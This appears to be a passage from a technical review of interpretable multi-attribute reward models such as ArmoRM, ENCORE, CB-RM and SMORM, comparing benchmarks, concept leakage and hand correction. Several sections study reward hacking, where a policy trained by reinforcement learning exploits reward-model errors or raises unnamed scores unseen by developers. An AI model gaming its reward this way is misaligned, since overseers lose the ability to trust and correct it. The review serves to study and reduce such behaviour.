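ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its frozen hidden states. Its score is close to the 89.3 that Wang and colleagues list for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 model, which has 340 billion parameters to ArmoRM's 8 billion. They also trained a version that uses the same weights for every prompt, which shows where the improvement came from.

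| RewardBench category | Original Bradley–Terry model | Nineteen scores, fixed weights | Nineteen scores, gating network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 62.3 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 92.5 | 97.3 |
| Prior sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 75.3 | 74.3 |
| **Overall** | **83.6** | **84.9** | **89.0** |

With fixed weights, the nineteen scores improve on the original model by only 1.3 points on RewardBench. Letting the weights depend on the prompt adds another 4.1 points, mostly in Chat Hard and Reasoning, but slightly lowers the score on easy chat prompts. Wang and colleagues trained both sets of weights in the same setup, so the gain from prompt-dependent weights is probably real, at least on this benchmark. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* reports a score of 66.5 for ArmoRM on the newer RewardBench 2.

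These figures measure how often the final reward picks the better answer, not whether the honesty score responds to honesty. Swapping the labels "honesty" and "code style" would leave every reward unchanged, and so would leave the 89.0 unchanged. A high score also doesn't show that named attributes were useful, because a gating network might do about as well with nineteen unnamed directions. Comparing the two would test this, and work on a later vision-language model comes close to that comparison.

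### Do the nineteen names fit?

An example from Wang and colleagues on the model's download page gives some reason for doubt. For a HelpSteer prompt that asks for synonyms of "beautiful", the largest final coefficients by magnitude are code complexity (0.199), verbosity (−0.109) and UltraFeedback's instruction-following (0.079).

A list of synonyms contains no code. Perhaps the code-complexity score responds to something more general when there is no code to judge, and using it helps the gating network predict preferences. Or answers to this prompt may hardly differ on code complexity, in which case the large coefficient has little effect on the ranking. In both cases, a reader who interpreted the coefficient literally would conclude that ArmoRM judges synonym lists largely by how complex their code is. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't prevent this, because it trains the gating network to predict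 preferences correctly whether or not the scores suit the prompt.

The same case also allows a small check of the scores against human ratings. ArmoRM predicted 2.8 for helpfulness (human raters gave 3), 2.9 for correctness (3), 3.5 for coherence (4), 1.4 for complexity (2) and 1.3 for verbosity (2). The predictions are fairly close for helpfulness and correctness but weaker for complexity and verbosity. Verbosity has the largest error, and ArmoRM uses that score to correct all the others. One answer is too little evidence to judge the scores by.

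In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna and colleagues point out that ArmoRM repeats concepts. It has helpfulness scores from both HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, and HelpSteer's correctness is close to UltraFeedback's truthfulness. Wang and colleagues deliberately kept such pairs separate because different judges had followed different rubrics. That is a sensible way to treat the data, but it makes the weights hard to interpret, as with helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2. Four other scores (UltraFeedback's overall score, the Prometheus score and two from Argilla) do not correspond to a particular attribute, so any weight on them leaves part of the reward unexplained.

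Laguna and colleagues also object that the labels are spread unevenly across datasets, which could introduce bias. For example, BeaverTails supplies every safety label. If its unsafe answers share some other property, such as being blunt or short, the regression can also use that property to predict safety, and there are no safety labels from other kinds of prompts to correct it.

Their next objection is that the frozen hidden states come from a model already trained on some of the same preference data. Preference training shapes the hidden state to predict which answer people prefer overall. If good answers tend to be good in several ways at once, nineteen regressions on that hidden state can all rely on the same information about overall quality and still predict their ratings fairly well. Laguna and colleagues found something similar in their own experiments. When a language model had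 probably already been trained on UltraFeedback, its hidden states showed strong correlations between concepts, and training on concept labels gave no further improvement.

The most serious criticism is that Wang and colleagues did not evaluate the individual concepts. They could at least have reported how well each score predicts held-out ratings. Laguna and colleagues add that earlier work assumes access to all concept labels. That criticism seems less fair to ArmoRM, which handles missing ratings by ignoring them, though it needs a large set of ratings for every score before training begins.

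The gating network is also hard to interpret. It has roughly 6.3 million parameters, while the layer that computes the nineteen scores has about 78,000. Anyone can print the weights the network assigns to the scores for a given prompt, but the printout doesn't explain why it assigns them. Rewording a prompt without changing the request could shift these weights, and the only way to find out is to test it.

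### ENCORE: fixed weights based on entropy

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, object to ArmoRM's gating network for this reason and propose weights that a reader can check by hand. Their method, ENCORE, scores answers on ten safety rules, such as avoiding toxic language and respecting privacy. They had Llama-3 70B rate both answers in about 70,000 preference pairs on each rule, using a scale from 0 to 1, and trained a ten-output reward model on these ratings.

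The weights depend on how spread out each rule's ratings are. Entropy measures this. If a rule gives rating $z$ with frequency $p(z)$, its entropy is $H = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$, which is zero when every answer gets the same rating and largest when all ratings are equally common. The weight of rule $k$ is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/2}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/2}}.$$

A rule with an entropy of 1 thus gets about 1.65 times the weight of a rule with an entropy of 2.

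The case for doing this is mainly empirical. Li and colleagues checked how often each rule alone picked the answer that people preferred, and found that rules with higher entropy did so less often. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.96 on one preference dataset and −0.84 on the other. It remained strong when they used a smaller model to produce the ratings or raised the number of rules to twenty.

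Their theoretical argument is less convincing. They prove that Bradley–Terry training gives almost no weight to a rule that doesn't rate better answers above worse ones, and they equate such rules with high-entropy ones. But a high-entropy rule can still rank answers correctly. Suppose a rule spreads its ratings evenly from 0 to 1 and always puts the better answer in the upper half and the worse one in the lower half. ENCORE would give this rule the smallest weight because its entropy is as high as possible, even though it is right every time.

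Low entropy has the opposite problem, because a rule that gives every answer the same rating has zero entropy and gets the largest weight. Li and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely, and think constant ratings might be justified because every answer satisfies the rule. Such a rule would not harm the rankings, since it adds the same amount to every reward. The weights would be misleading, though, because the rule with the largest weight would never affect a comparison.

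ENCORE reached 88.5% accuracy on the safety tasks in RewardBench. With the same model, a gating network like ArmoRM's reached 86.0%, equal weights 85.5%, and random weights 84.2% on average. Nearly all of ENCORE's lead over the gating network comes from one of the five test sets, where it scored 91.9% against 77.2%. ENCORE did slightly worse than the gating network on harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

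The gating network beat equal weights by only 0.5 points here, compared with its 4.1-point lead over fixed weights in ArmoRM. This is probably because all of these prompts concern safety, so there is less to gain from adapting the weights. ENCORE's weights are easier to interpret because they don't adapt to the prompt, but this means its privacy rule has the same weight for a question about explosives as for a request for somebody's home address.

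### Choosing a few dimensions for each prompt

A model from 2026 keeps weights that depend on the prompt, but uses only a few dimensions at a time and trains the choice on labels. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, built VL-MDR, a reward model for answers to questions about images. It has 21 named dimensions, including object counting, object location, geometry and harmful content. From the image and the question, one part of the model predicts how relevant each dimension is, and the model keeps the top three. Another part gives the answer a score $s_k$ on every dimension, and a third supplies the numbers $u_k$ that set the weights. With $m_k = 1$ for the three selected dimensions and 0 for the rest, the reward is

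$$R = \sum_k \alpha_k\,\sigma(s_k), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{m_k e^{u_k}}{\sum_j m_j e^{u_j}}.$$

The other eighteen dimensions have a weight of exactly zero. An explanation of a reward therefore has three terms, where ArmoRM's can have nineteen.

VL-MDR also learns relevance differently. ArmoRM's gating network learns its weights from preferences alone, which is how code complexity could rank first for a question about synonyms. For VL-MDR, three large vision-language models picked the three most relevant dimensions for each question and compared the two answers on each dimension. Chen and colleagues kept about 321,000 of 414,000 pairs, those on which the three models agreed with one another and with the original preference label. The relevance labels directly train VL-MDR to select object counting when a question involves counting, but Chen and colleagues warn that the labels may carry the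 biases of the models that produced them.

An ablation on 200,000 pairs is similar to the experiment missing from the ArmoRM paper. The table gives accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a set of answer pairs about images.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 64.55% |
| 21 dimensions with selection, no preference labels for each dimension | 68.72% |
| 7 broader dimensions with selection and labels | 67.12% |
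| 21 dimensions with labels, no selection | 69.77% |
| Full VL-MDR | 70.81% |

The full model beats a single score by about 6.3 points. Two thirds of that gain remains when the 21 scores get no preference labels of their own in training, even though little then makes each score measure the attribute it is named after. That version also beats the one with seven labelled dimensions. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having many scores and choosing among them, and ArmoRM's improvement on RewardBench may have a similar source. The labels add about 2 points, and selecting dimensions adds 1 point to a model that already has labels.

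Naming a dimension after an area doesn't guarantee good judgement in that area, either. VL-MDR has three dimensions for safety and ethics, but it was right on only 51.2% of the safety pairs in Multimodal RewardBench, about as often as guessing. It reached 81.3% on the safety part of another benchmark.

The labels may also fail to separate the dimensions. In 64.3% of the original pairs, the judgements on all three selected dimensions matched the overall preference. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the labels are reliable, but a halo effect in the AI judges would produce the same pattern.

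## Concept bottleneck reward models: named attributes learned from few labels

Wang and colleagues fitted ArmoRM's nineteen scores to about 585,000 rated examples. Few developers could pay people for that many ratings, and many of the ratings probably add little information. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, a workshop paper from 2025, presents a reward model called CB-RM that needs fewer labels. Its training method collects attribute labels in batches, using a formula to choose the labels that should improve the model most.

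### The concept bottleneck

The design comes from image recognition. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a network to grade arthritis in knee x-rays in two steps. The first part, $g$, predicts ten clinical concepts from the image, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second part, $f$, computes the grade from those ten numbers and never receives the image itself:

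$$\hat y = f(g(x))$$

The restriction had little effect on accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 3, the bottleneck model's typical error was 0.42, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. The second task was to identify a bird's species from a photograph. The best bottleneck model, which predicted the species from 112 attributes such as wing colour, was wrong on 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

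There are three ways to train $g$ and $f$. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, $g$ is trained first, and $f$ then learns from its predictions. In joint training, both are trained at once to minimise $L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{concept}}$, so concept predictions can drift from their labels if that helps with the final task. A larger $\lambda$ penalises this drift more. CB-RM uses joint training and weights the two losses equally.

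### A bottleneck that outputs a reward

CB-RM computes a score $c_k$ for each concept from the prompt and the answer, and a weight $w_k$ for each concept from the prompt alone. The reward is the sum of their products:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\,c_k(x,y), \qquad c_k \sim \mathcal N(\mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

The weights depend on the prompt, as in ArmoRM, but the definition allows them to be negative, so complexity can count against an answer.

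Each score is a Gaussian distribution instead of a single number, so the model also estimates how uncertain the score is. When it compares two answers, it subtracts the means and adds the variances. If one answer has a mean helpfulness of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the other has a mean of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the difference has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$.

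Like preference labels, concept labels compare two answers, but each comparison is on a single attribute, such as truthfulness or readability. This matches each dimension to a named attribute, which preference labels alone can't do. As with Bradley–Terry rewards, comparisons don't determine where zero falls on each dimension.

### Choosing which label to buy

An annotator could be asked about any combination of an answer pair and a concept. Laguna and colleagues used 70% of UltraFeedback's prompts for training. With one pair per prompt and ten concepts, covering every combination would take about 450,000 labels. CB-RM instead collects a small batch (apparently 320 labels), retrains, and then chooses the next batch.

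The rule that worked best picks the questions with the highest expected information gain. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, give the formula. Let $s$ be the unknown label and $\theta$ the model's parameters, for which the data so far leave many plausible values. Then

$$\text{gain} = H\big[\mathbb E_\theta\,p(s \mid \theta)\big] - \mathbb E_\theta\big[H[p(s \mid \theta)]\big],$$

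where $H$ is entropy, which ENCORE uses to set its weights, here measured in bits. The first term is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The second is the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. The gain is large when different plausible parameters give confident but conflicting predictions, because the label will then rule some of them out.

Houlsby and colleagues show that this equals the expected drop in uncertainty about the parameters themselves. That drop is hard to compute directly for a model with many parameters, but the entropy of a yes-or-no label is easy to compute.

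The example below has only two plausible parameter settings, both equally likely, and uses the logistic function to turn score differences into probabilities.

| Question | Score difference (A − B) | Probability of "A" | Entropy of average | Average entropy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer is more truthful? (They contradict each other.) | +2 or −2 | 0.88 or 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.53 | **0.47** |
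| Which is more readable? (They are equally clear.) | 0 or 0 | 0.50 or 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **0.00** |
| Which is more verbose? (A is a page, B a sentence.) | +8 or +4 | 0.9997 or 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.07 | **0.01** |

The truthfulness label is worth collecting because it would favour one setting over the other. The readability label is just as hard to predict, but both settings give each answer a 50% chance, so the label would not help distinguish between them. Houlsby and colleagues warn that a rule based only on the label's uncertainty can keep choosing uninformative questions like this one.

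Laguna and colleagues compared information gain with three other rules. Random choice is equally likely to pick any of the three questions. The variance rule picks the concept whose score difference is most uncertain. Truthfulness and verbosity tie under this rule because both differences vary by 2 either way, even though the answer to the verbosity question is obvious.

The influence rule fixes concept $k$ at a set value, measures how much the reward gap changes, and adds a tenth of the variance. If both answers get the same fixed value, the change is $|w_k\,\Delta c_k|$, the concept's current contribution to the gap. In the example, this change is zero for truthfulness, whose average difference is zero, and $6|w_k|$ for verbosity. The influence rule would therefore rank the obvious question about verbosity above the useful one about truthfulness, unless verbosity had no weight.

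(The CB-RM paper prints the two terms of the information gain in the opposite order. Taken literally, that would favour the least informative labels, so it is presumably a misprint.)

### The UltraFeedback experiment

The ten concepts were helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. Laguna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare two answers on each concept, on a scale from 0 (the first is clearly better) to 1 (the second is), instead of using UltraFeedback's original ratings. Small one-layer networks computed the scores and weights from the hidden states of Llama-2 7B.

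Over five random seeds, concept accuracy rose fastest with information gain, followed by the influence rule. The variance rule made little difference. Preference accuracy was about the same under all four. The paper presents these results as learning curves without a table of final accuracies, so it is hard to say how many labels information gain saves.

GPT-4o, not people, supplied the concept labels. The experiment shows that CB-RM can learn GPT-4o's judgements of honesty or readability from fewer labels, but it does not show whether people would agree with those judgements. The paper also criticises ArmoRM for repeating concepts, yet its own list includes correctness, truthfulness and honesty, which GPT-4o may not separate well.

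Laguna and colleagues also derived the preference labels from GPT-4o rather than from people, computing them as a linear combination of its ten concept scores to keep the final reward interpretable. A weighted sum of those ten concepts could therefore reproduce the preferences by construction. Human preferences might depend on things outside the list, such as humour or formatting, and this experiment can't show how well CB-RM would work in that case.

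This makes the flat preference accuracy more puzzling, because if preferences are a weighted sum of the concepts, better concept scores should improve preference predictions. Laguna and colleagues attribute the instability of preference accuracy to noisy or biased feedback. Another possibility is that joint training had already let the scores capture overall quality from the preference labels, so they could predict preferences accurately before they matched the concepts they were named after.

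The Llama-3 8B encoder gained little or nothing from further concept labels, whichever rule chose them. Laguna and colleagues attribute this to its probable exposure to UltraFeedback in training. But Llama-3 is also a stronger model than Llama-2, and might represent these concepts well without seeing the dataset. Testing a strong encoder that predates UltraFeedback, or using new concept labels on fresh answers, would help separate the two explanations. If Llama-3's strength is the reason, choosing labels carefully may matter little for the encoders developers now use.

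### Concept leakage

Concept leakage can occur even when a concept score is accurate. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) built an extreme case from images of handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their bottleneck had two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the task was to predict whether a digit was odd or even. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no", and predictions based only on those values could be no better than 50% accurate. The bottleneck reached 69% because a score for "is a 4" also reflects how much a digit resembles a 4, and this resemblance helps predict whether the other digits are odd or even.

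The same can happen in a reward model if people prefer answers that cite sources and no concept covers sources. Joint training could add 0.3 to the readability score of every answer with a citation. If readability has a weight of 2, the reward rises by 0.6, and the chance of beating an otherwise equal answer goes from 50% to 65%. As long as most pairs differ in readability by much more than 0.3, the model will still identify the more readable answer almost every time, so its concept accuracy stays high even though part of the readability score is now a bonus for citations.

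Detecting this requires a measure of surplus information. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use mutual information, $I(a;b)$, which is how much knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. If $c_i$ is the true value of a concept, $\hat c_i$ the predicted score and $y$ the final label, leakage is present when

$$I(\hat c_i; y) > I(c_i; y) \quad\text{or}\quad I(\hat c_i; c_j) > I(c_i; c_j).$$

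The score contains more information than the true concept does about the final label in the first case, and about another concept in the second.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both measures to four kinds of bottleneck, with one training run each. ProbCBM, which like CB-RM represents concepts as probability distributions, had the worst scores, 0.108 and 0.041, compared with 0.052 and 0.012 for a plain bottleneck. ECBM scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score is reassuring only if the output depends on the concepts.

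Laguna and colleagues acknowledge the problem but report no leakage score for CB-RM, even though Laguna also worked on Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues' (2025) *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, which proposes one. Measuring leakage in CB-RM would take some care, because a yes-or-no label for truthfulness records only which answer is more truthful, not by how much. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as any information the scores give about the final label beyond what the yes-or-no concept labels give. If a score correctly showed that one answer was much more truthful, that would help to predict the preference, and this definition would count the extra help as leakage.

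### Remedies, and a case for tolerating leakage

Several obvious remedies only partly work. Training the concepts separately removes the incentive to adapt them to the final task, but Mahinpei and colleagues had already done this in the digit experiment, and the problem still appeared. They also gave the network a spare dimension for a missing concept, but it didn't reliably capture that concept. Making the concept representations uncorrelated wasn't enough either, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. ArmoRM's verbosity correction has the same limitation.

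A stricter remedy is to train the two parts independently and round every concept to yes or no. Parisini and colleagues treat such models as free of leakage by definition, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about the input. Rounding would also badly limit a reward model, because a slightly more helpful answer would gain as much as a far more helpful one. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) keeps the graded scores and penalises surplus information during training. Its models started well ahead of yes-or-no models and improved faster when a user corrected only a few concepts.

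*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against trying to eliminate leakage, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model restricted to them will be inaccurate. On the bird task with only 22 attributes, an independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of species. A model with 500 additional unnamed values reached 73.3%, and its named concepts were about as accurate.

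The second model also needed a change to its training, so Espinosa Zarlenga added a loss that measures the model's errors when every named concept is set to its true value. This encourages the unnamed values to supply only information the concepts lack. With the added loss, correcting concepts by hand improved the model's predictions, and the five largest weights for each species were nearly the same as in the independently trained bottleneck.

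This argument works well for a classifier, but I think it is weaker for a reward model. Classifying a photograph of a bird doesn't change the photograph, whereas reinforcement learning pushes a language model towards whatever earns reward. If unnamed values contribute to the reward, training can raise those values while every named score stays the same, and a developer who watches only the named scores will miss the change.

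### Correcting a score by hand

A bottleneck is attractive partly because a person can replace a wrong concept value and see the output change. When Koh and colleagues gave their x-ray model the true values of just two concepts, its typical error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But when they trained a joint model with a very small $\lambda$, corrections made its predictions slightly worse, because its concept values didn't match the real concepts well.

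Parisini and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the model's concepts, so training may encode this information in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the information about spread.

In CB-RM, correcting a score by $\delta$ changes the reward by $w_k\delta$. Suppose answer A leads B by 0.6 overall. Truthfulness has a weight of 0.8 and a score difference of 1.5, so it contributes 1.2 to that lead. A reviewer notices that A contains an invented quotation and changes the difference to −0.5. Truthfulness now contributes −0.4, and B leads by 1.0. The reviewer has to choose the size of the new difference because the labels record only which answer is better. For the bird task, Koh and colleagues solved a similar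 problem by using a very low or very high value from the range of scores seen in training.

Laguna and colleagues did not test whether correcting individual concept scores improves CB-RM's predictions. They change the scores only inside the influence rule, to choose labels. In the closest test on a reward with named parts, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (*From Constitutions to Control*, 2026) edited the weights instead. This changes how much a concept counts in every answer rather than fixing a single mistaken score.

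Gaebler and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 scoring criteria, and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scored each answer on these criteria, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores. They fitted the weights to the same language model's rankings of the answers. For each edited reward, they picked the highest-scoring answer to every prompt and fine-tuned the model on those answers.

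The edits mostly had the intended effect. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering it on liberal ones made three language models more conservative, including on topics left out of training, and barely changed how harmful their answers were. A higher weight on helpfulness made answers more helpful but also more harmful. For Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. Gaebler and colleagues could see the problem because the weight had a name. Replacing it with a penalty made the model's judgements of a text depend less on whether the user liked it.

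In another experiment relevant to leakage, they altered some preference labels to favour job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. Models trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias, while those trained with the weighted criteria changed little. The criteria can record that an answer treats men and women differently, but not which it favours, so the biased labels had few ways to affect the reward. Also, unlike CB-RM's scores, the criterion scores came from a judge that was not trained on the preference labels.

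The fine-tuning applied only mild optimization pressure, because it chose from a fixed set of candidate answers. Reinforcement learning would let the language model search for answers that exploit errors in the 89 scores. Gaebler and colleagues leave open how well the named weights would then control the model's behaviour.

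## SMORM: attribute scores trained together with an overall preference score

When a reward is a weighted sum of attribute scores, a language model can increase it by raising just one positively weighted score. It is therefore too strong to argue, as is common, that splitting a reward into several dimensions makes reward hacking harder because the model must do well on every attribute at once. Separate dimensions could still help in other ways, for instance by isolating an attribute that the reward should ignore, or by improving the hidden state from which the reward is computed.

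### ODIN: a separate output for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, isolated one attribute in order to throw it away. Their reward model has two linear outputs on the same hidden state, a quality score $r_Q = w_Q \cdot h$ and a length score $r_L = w_L \cdot h$. The Bradley–Terry loss applies to the sum of the two, and three further terms push length into the second output:

$$L = L_{\text{BT}}(r_Q + r_L) + |\rho(r_Q, \ell)| - \rho(r_L, \ell) + |w_Q \cdot w_L|$$

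Here $\ell$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation across a training batch. The last term keeps the two weight vectors at right angles. During reinforcement learning, only $r_Q$ serves as the reward.

A program can count tokens, so there is little doubt about what the length output should measure. The quality output is named by elimination, since it is whatever predicts preferences without correlating with length. *ODIN* notes that the method can leave one output without its own supervision, but not all of them.

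On held-out pairs from a dataset of human-written conversations, the rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's $\tau$) fell from 0.422 to 0.008, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the quality score still tended to pick the longer answer. It agreed with people 82.4% of the time when they preferred the longer answer and 45.4% of the time when they preferred the shorter one, compared with 86.8% and 39.3% for an ordinary reward model. One likely reason is that the penalty measures correlation across answers to different prompts and doesn't compare the lengths of the two answers in a pair. Longer answers may also have been better in ways that are easier to detect.

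The policies (the language models trained against the reward) improved. Chen, Zhu and colleagues compared policies whose answers had similar average lengths, so that a judge's preference for long answers could not decide the result. At each of three lengths, eight students preferred the answers from ODIN's policies to those from policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. ODIN is limited because a developer has to know in advance which attribute to remove.

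### One hidden state, two losses

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, keep the extra outputs and use them for several attributes. Their model is called SMORM, for joint single and multi-objective reward model. One output gives an overall preference score $r_s = w_s \cdot h$. The others give attribute scores $\hat a_k = w_k \cdot h$, with the five attributes of HelpSteer2 in most of the experiments. The training loss adds the two losses that earlier models used separately:

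$$L = -\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma(w_s \cdot (h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}))\big] + \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k}(w_k \cdot h - a_k)^2\Big]$$

The first average is over preference pairs and the second is over rated answers. The two datasets need not share any prompts. Unlike ArmoRM, SMORM trains the whole network, so both losses affect the hidden state.

After training, there are three ways to compute the reward. SMORM-F uses the preference score alone. SMORM-L uses the plain mean of the attribute scores. SMORM-M averages the preference and attribute outputs.

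SMORM-F's attribute scores influence the hidden state during training but are not used to compute the reward. They therefore give a developer a separate assessment of a response but don't explain its reward.

SMORM-L computes the reward from named scores, but it counts verbosity as a merit. In the HelpSteer2 example about religious comments in a song, the human ratings average 2.4 for "No" and 2.8 for the full sentence, so SMORM-L's formula would score the full sentence higher. NVIDIA's weights, which penalise verbosity, give "No" the higher score. SMORM-M has a further problem because attribute ratings run from 0 to 4, but a Bradley–Terry score is not confined to a similar range. Whichever output varies more will dominate the average.

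### What the theorem does and does not bound

Zhang and colleagues found that SMORM-F resisted hacking about as well as SMORM-M, and offer a theorem to explain why. It states that the mean attribute score $\bar a$ cannot fall too far below a multiple of the preference score:

$$\bar a(x,y) \ \ge\ c\, r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

The theorem assumes that hidden states have bounded length, that they vary in every direction in both datasets, and that both heads have reached the best possible weights for their data. It also assumes that the total of the predicted attribute scores is, on average, at least as high for preferred answers as for rejected ones.

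In the proof, the constant $c$ works out to the average lead of preferred answers in mean attribute score, divided by their average lead in preference score. If these leads are 0.2 and 0.4, $c$ is 0.5.

Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is 0.3. An answer with a preference score of 6 must then have a mean attribute score of at least 2.7. The following scores satisfy the bound:

| Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Mean |
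|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |

This answer is fluent, technical, long and entirely wrong. The theorem bounds only the average, so high scores on some attributes can make up for a zero on another, and padding helps meet the bound.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the two kinds of score rank answers the same way. Another answer with a preference score of 5 has a lower bound of 2.2, but its actual mean could be 3.5. It would then have a lower preference score than the first answer but a higher mean attribute score. Zhang and colleagues correctly stress that a higher preference score implies a higher lower bound, but an answer's actual mean can be well above its bound.

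The size of $\varepsilon$ matters even more, because the theorem is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is small. If hidden states are bounded, both scores are bounded too, so for any $c$ the inequality holds if $\varepsilon$ is large enough. Zhang and colleagues do not estimate $\varepsilon$. In their proof, it grows as the smallest variance of the preference differences in any direction shrinks. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and the differences probably vary very little along some directions, so the bound could easily be too loose to use.

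The proof also replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared loss whose target is a gap of exactly 1 in every pair. The stated justification is that both losses lead to weights pointing in the same direction, which isn't true in general. The squared loss is the same for a correct gap of 3 as for a wrong gap of −1, while the Bradley–Terry losses are 0.05 and 1.31.

The theorem also takes the hidden state as given. It would hold just as well for two heads fitted to a frozen network, so it can't explain why training them together helps. Under a second theorem, joint training helps because attribute ratings carry extra information about the network's shared parameters, which makes both scores more accurate with enough data. This requires a single setting of the network that is right for both kinds of label. If raters' attribute scores and people's preferences require incompatible hidden states,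 the second loss could make the preference score worse.

### Tests of reward hacking

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. In the main test, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models built on Gemma-2B, a small open model, with about 80,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection. They took attribute scores only from HelpSteer2 examples that also appear in the Skywork data, so SMORM got extra labels but no extra answers. They trained and tested the policy, another copy of Gemma-2B, on prompts from a different collection, Unified-Feedback.

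They put pressure on each reward model in two ways. One was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on 20,000 prompts and without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one. A usual measure of how far this selection moves the policy's answers is

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

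which rises from 0 to about 5 as $n$ goes from 1 to 405. A separate 7B reward model, fine-tuned on all of Unified-Feedback, scored the resulting answers and served as the standard of true quality.

| Reward model | True-quality score under PPO | True-quality score under best-of-$n$ |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | fell | rose slightly |
| GRM (also trained to keep generating text) | rose | fell |
| Separate preference and attribute models, averaged | rose steadily | rose, but ended below an ordinary reward model |
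| SMORM-F and SMORM-M | rose most | rose most |

Removing length was therefore not enough to prevent hacking here. Averaging two separately trained models helped, but the weak attribute model limited the improvement, a problem that joint training avoided. When built on the larger Mistral-7B, the ordinary reward model and GRM showed no clear hacking on the new prompts, though SMORM still did better. Some of the hacking risk in the first test seems to come from using a very small reward model.

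The main weakness is that another reward model serves as the standard of quality. If it shares a bias with SMORM, a policy that exploits the bias scores higher on both, and the graph shows steady improvement. As a partial check, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare answers to 500 prompts. Policies trained with SMORM-F beat those trained with an ordinary reward model 75.7% of the time and lost 23.8%. Against GRM, they won 69.5% and lost 30.1%. But Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o to consider depth and level of detail, and unlike in the ODIN experiments, they did not match answers by length.

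Joint training also made both kinds of score more accurate. The table gives RewardBench scores for models built on Mistral-7B and trained on 40,000 preference pairs and HelpSteer2's 20,000 rated answers.

| Score used as the reward | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score | 68.5 | 77.8 |
| Mean of the attribute scores | 66.0 | 79.9 |
| Attribute scores with a gating network | – | 89.0 |

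The last figure is the basis for the claim that a 7B model can beat a 70B one, since NVIDIA's 70B model scored 88.8 on the same average. Both learned their attributes from HelpSteer2. But the 7B model was also trained on the 40,000 preference pairs and used a gating network like ArmoRM's, whereas the 70B model uses the same attribute weights for every prompt. Replacing a plain mean with a gating network accounts for 9.1 points, so the comparison reflects weighting as much as joint training. An 8B version matched ArmoRM with about a thirtieth of the attribute ratings.

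It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from using named attributes. In a smaller experiment with a 3B model, Zhang and colleagues made the preference pairs by adding up HelpSteer2's own attribute ratings, so the pairs contained no new information. Joint training still raised the attribute scores' RewardBench result from 51.3 to 56.8. Both figures are close to chance, but the increase suggests that combining a comparison loss with a rating loss is useful in itself. A good control would replace the five attributes with a single rating of overall quality for the same answers. If the preference score resisted hacking equally well, that would suggest the resistance doesn't depend on named attributes.

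### Whether the attribute scores fit their names better

Zhang and colleagues also report results for each attribute score on RM-Bench, which come closer to testing whether the scores measure the attributes they are named after. The benchmark pairs a better answer with a worse one and varies their style. The table shows the average lead of the better answer on three attributes, in normalised units.

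| Attribute and training | Same style | Better answer is concise, worse one detailed | Better answer is detailed, worse one concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, ratings only | 0.00 | 0.32 | −0.32 |
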